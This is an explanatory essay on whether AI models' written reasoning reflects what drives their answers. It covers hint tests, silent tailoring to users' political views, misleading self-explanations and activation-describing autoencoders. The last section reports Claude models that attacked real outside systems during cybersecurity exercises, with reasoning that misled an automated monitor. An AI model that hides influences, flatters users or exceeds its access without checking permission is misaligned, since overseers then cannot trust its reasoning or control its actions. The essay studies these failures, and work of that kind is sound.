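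Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece can depend on everything already written. If a model multiplies 47 by 36 in steps, the written steps can help produce the answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may still have no effect on that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) contrasts answers that depend on the written reasoning with answers that the model gets straight from the prompt. In the second case, the reasoning may contain everything needed to reach the answer and still be a rationalisation. Researchers can look for such rationalisations by cutting the reasoning short or altering it and checking whether the answer changes.

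### Slipping in a hint

The most common test of written reasoning plants an influence that the researchers know about. *CRoS* (2026) uses a careful version:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Count how many of these have reasoning that acknowledges the hint's influence.

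If a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of them, it scores 30%. Because the model was right without the hint and the hinted answer is wrong, the hint very probably caused the switch. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They suggested an answer in the prompt, or arranged the worked examples so that the right option was always "(A)". Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the suggestion or the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time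 and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

A hint in the prompt can also reduce how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looked for individual steps that affected the final answer. It found at least one such step in 58% of responses to 100 questions when the prompt contained no hint, compared with 15% when it contained one. Even without a hint, 42% of responses had no single step that affected the answer.

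### Measurements on newer models

Models in use in 2026 still leave some influences on their answers out of their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers planted signs of what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model could see whether the user was liberal or conservative.

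The sign appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had supposedly fetched, such as the user's emails. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model had to infer them. Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the model had taken no firm position on the same question without the sign. They then measured how often answers took the user's side (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often the reasoning behind those answers stated a decision to suit the user (the verbalised commitment rate, VCR). The share of answers that followed the preference silently is

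silent adoption = CFR × (1 − VCR)

If half of the answers take the user's side and 40% of those include a stated decision to do so, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. This measure is stricter than most earlier ones because a passing mention that the user is conservative doesn't count as a stated decision.

Across the models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how it was delivered. Every model stated its decision most often when the user's message contained a plain summary, and least often when the tool returned raw material. In all 15 models, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for the tool's material.

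These rates probably include some coincidences, because each question has two sides and an answer can match the user's view without being influenced by it. In those cases, reasoning that mentions no influence is accurate. If the fetched material influenced the models less, more of the matches with it would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap. The rates also depend on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged what counted as a stated decision. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more stated decisions for every model, but the main comparisons came out the same way.

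Gema and colleagues asked for more openness by instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in openness between the two sources narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that they became less open about the user's message.

They also tested how well GPT-5.6-Luna could spot tailored answers with and without the reasoning. With the reasoning, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reasoning added at most 0.019 to its score, so the conversation and the answer were almost all it needed to do better than guessing by that much.

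Models are less able to leave an influence out of their written reasoning when using it takes work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints that had to be decoded, for example by solving an arithmetic expression. A model that can't decode a hint in one go has to write out the steps, where a reader can see them. The models also tended to write out their use of a hint when they could have decoded it silently, though nobody had asked them to conceal anything. A model can use a user's political leaning without decoding it, so reading the reasoning is a weaker safeguard against flattery than against a complicated plan.

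### Do self-explanations help predict a model?

Hint tests reveal what an explanation omits. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured what an explanation adds. In their test, a model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and the description of a similar patient, and predicts how the first model will answer for that patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

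gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8/30, or about 27%. A gain of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative gain means they mislead on average.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. In most of these datasets, the similar case was a real entry that differed from the original in at most two features. The predictors were five language models. Explanations raised their accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%. The results therefore count against dismissing self-explanations as uninformative, although people might do better or worse than these predictors.

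Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

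Across the income questions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education as when they didn't. Differences in sex, race or age came with no such increase. So although the example above suggests a model hiding a bias, the models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used the most relevant features than disclosing their use of sensitive ones.

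A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model has no access to the process that produces its outputs. Mayne and colleagues' result doesn't require such access. A model that learned in training to treat a type of chest pain as a warning sign will probably both weigh it in a diagnosis and mention it in an explanation. Its explanation would then be a good guide to its next answer even if it had no access to how it reached the last one.

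### Why a good forecast can name the wrong cause

A language model might blame every loan refusal on the applicant's short time in their job when it is in fact reacting to age. Young people have usually spent less time in their jobs, so a reader who trusts the explanation will predict most decisions correctly, but an official investigating age discrimination will be badly misled. To show that the explanation is false, she needs cases that don't fit the usual pattern, such as a man of 24 who has been in his job for six years. If the test questions include few such cases, the explanation can still score well for helping readers predict the model's decisions.

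An explanation can also be true but of little use for prediction. "Her first name tipped the balance" might correctly report what caused one refusal, yet give almost no help in predicting decisions about people with other names.

A model can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other. The hint test checks whether an explanation reports one cause that the researchers planted. The prediction test checks whether an explanation helps predict the model's answers in similar cases, where a hint that appeared only in the original prompt won't matter. A developer who wants to know how a model will treat next week's applicants needs the prediction test. If our applicant suspects that her postcode counted against her, she needs something closer to the hint test.

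### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Readers can't run either test while reading, so they tend to judge an explanation by how plausible it is. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, which found that a model's explanation often persuades people even when the model's answer is wrong. According to Fan and colleagues, such explanations may also make people worse at noticing the error. Earlier work called this "adversarial helpfulness", because the explanation makes a wrong answer look right.

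Developers train language models to write coherent, helpful text, and the models tend to agree with their users. An explanation that fits a reader's beliefs will seem right to her, and readers readily take a model's words as the kind of reasons a person would have. Expertise should sometimes help. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may impress a layperson, while a doctor may see that the reasoning is flawed.

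Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument to be examined. In medicine, a model might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This works well when she can check the evidence. If a scan shows a fracture, she can set the bone regardless of why the model mentioned it. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but this is true mainly when the action depends on how the model works. For example, a developer who removes "short employment" from a lender's model because the model cited it may leave the real cause in place.

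### Putting an internal state into words

Another approach is to look inside the model instead of trusting what it writes. As a language model works, each layer produces *activations*, long lists of numbers that represent its internal state at that point. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two networks to turn these numbers into English and back:

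1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes a short description.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt numbers match the original ones.

The score compares the reconstructor's error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of the guess)

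A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Descriptions stay readable because both networks are first trained on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text that produced them, and because a penalty is added to the training. Some descriptions contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the text never mentions.

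In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. "The house with the blue door" may likewise be enough for a postman to find a house, but it doesn't tell him who lives there. In the case of the false king, if the reconstructor has learned that his name goes with texts about that dynasty, the name may help it rebuild the right numbers, and the false statement is rewarded.

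Šekrst and Geld hold that the best available check on an explanation is to intervene on the model and see whether it behaves as the explanation predicts. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had stood for something else, the replacement might not have produced that answer.

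Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran checks of this kind. In one, the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. In a similar test, they edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a disposition towards certain outputs, all of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

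Their argument about what the training reward can establish is sound, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are usually wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training. The descriptions have also led to findings that people could confirm without them. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The descriptions are therefore useful as leads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, claims more when it describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts".

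### From reasoning to a verdict of recklessness

Anthropic drew on all these kinds of evidence when it had to judge what its own models had done. During cybersecurity exercises, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outside organisations. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and a fuller study of four incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September.

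In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from the model's words alone.

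Anthropic gave fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, each piece of evidence from that incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the reasoning it wrote during the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment only about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed a decisive moment with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Its stated view of the situation seems to have had little influence on its actions. It abandoned its original plan only after an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet.

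Natural language autoencoders added weak evidence. In 44 of the 234 steps where the reasoning referred to a simulation, their descriptions of the model's internal state suggested that the environment was real. Other descriptions mentioned "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this wording may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the description may only summarise that text.

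The reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about half when it could not.

All of this describes what the models wrote and did. Anthropic judged that they had been reckless, and it defines recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". The table shows how it applied this definition to the three models it studied in depth.

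| Model | The target, according to its reasoning | What Anthropic criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | simulated | set aside strong evidence and never tested the question systematically |
| Internal research model | simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped | tested the question but read the results in favour of continuing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a real company taking part in the exercise | never checked whether it had permission |

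The assessment reaches its verdict by applying a duty of care towards outsiders to these findings. Under this duty, an agent with reason to think its actions may harm outsiders must stop or find out whether it may go on, even if it wants to finish a task. The assessment doesn't argue for this duty at length. Someone could accept every finding and still reject the verdict, because the models had been told they had no internet access and none of the prompts listed which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic answers that the evidence the models had should have outweighed the instructions.

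In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a risk, while someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent. Anthropic's definition doesn't mention awareness, so Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 can both fall under it, although one described its target as real and the other as simulated. Judging Mythos 5 by the legal standard would require evidence of whether it noticed the danger. When researchers paused the replay shortly after the model had settled on its plan and asked about real-world effects, about 88% of its answers acknowledged them. Later in the replay, almost none did. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly risked harm, but these answers are also a model's account of itself, and Anthropic found that such answers changed with the wording of the question.
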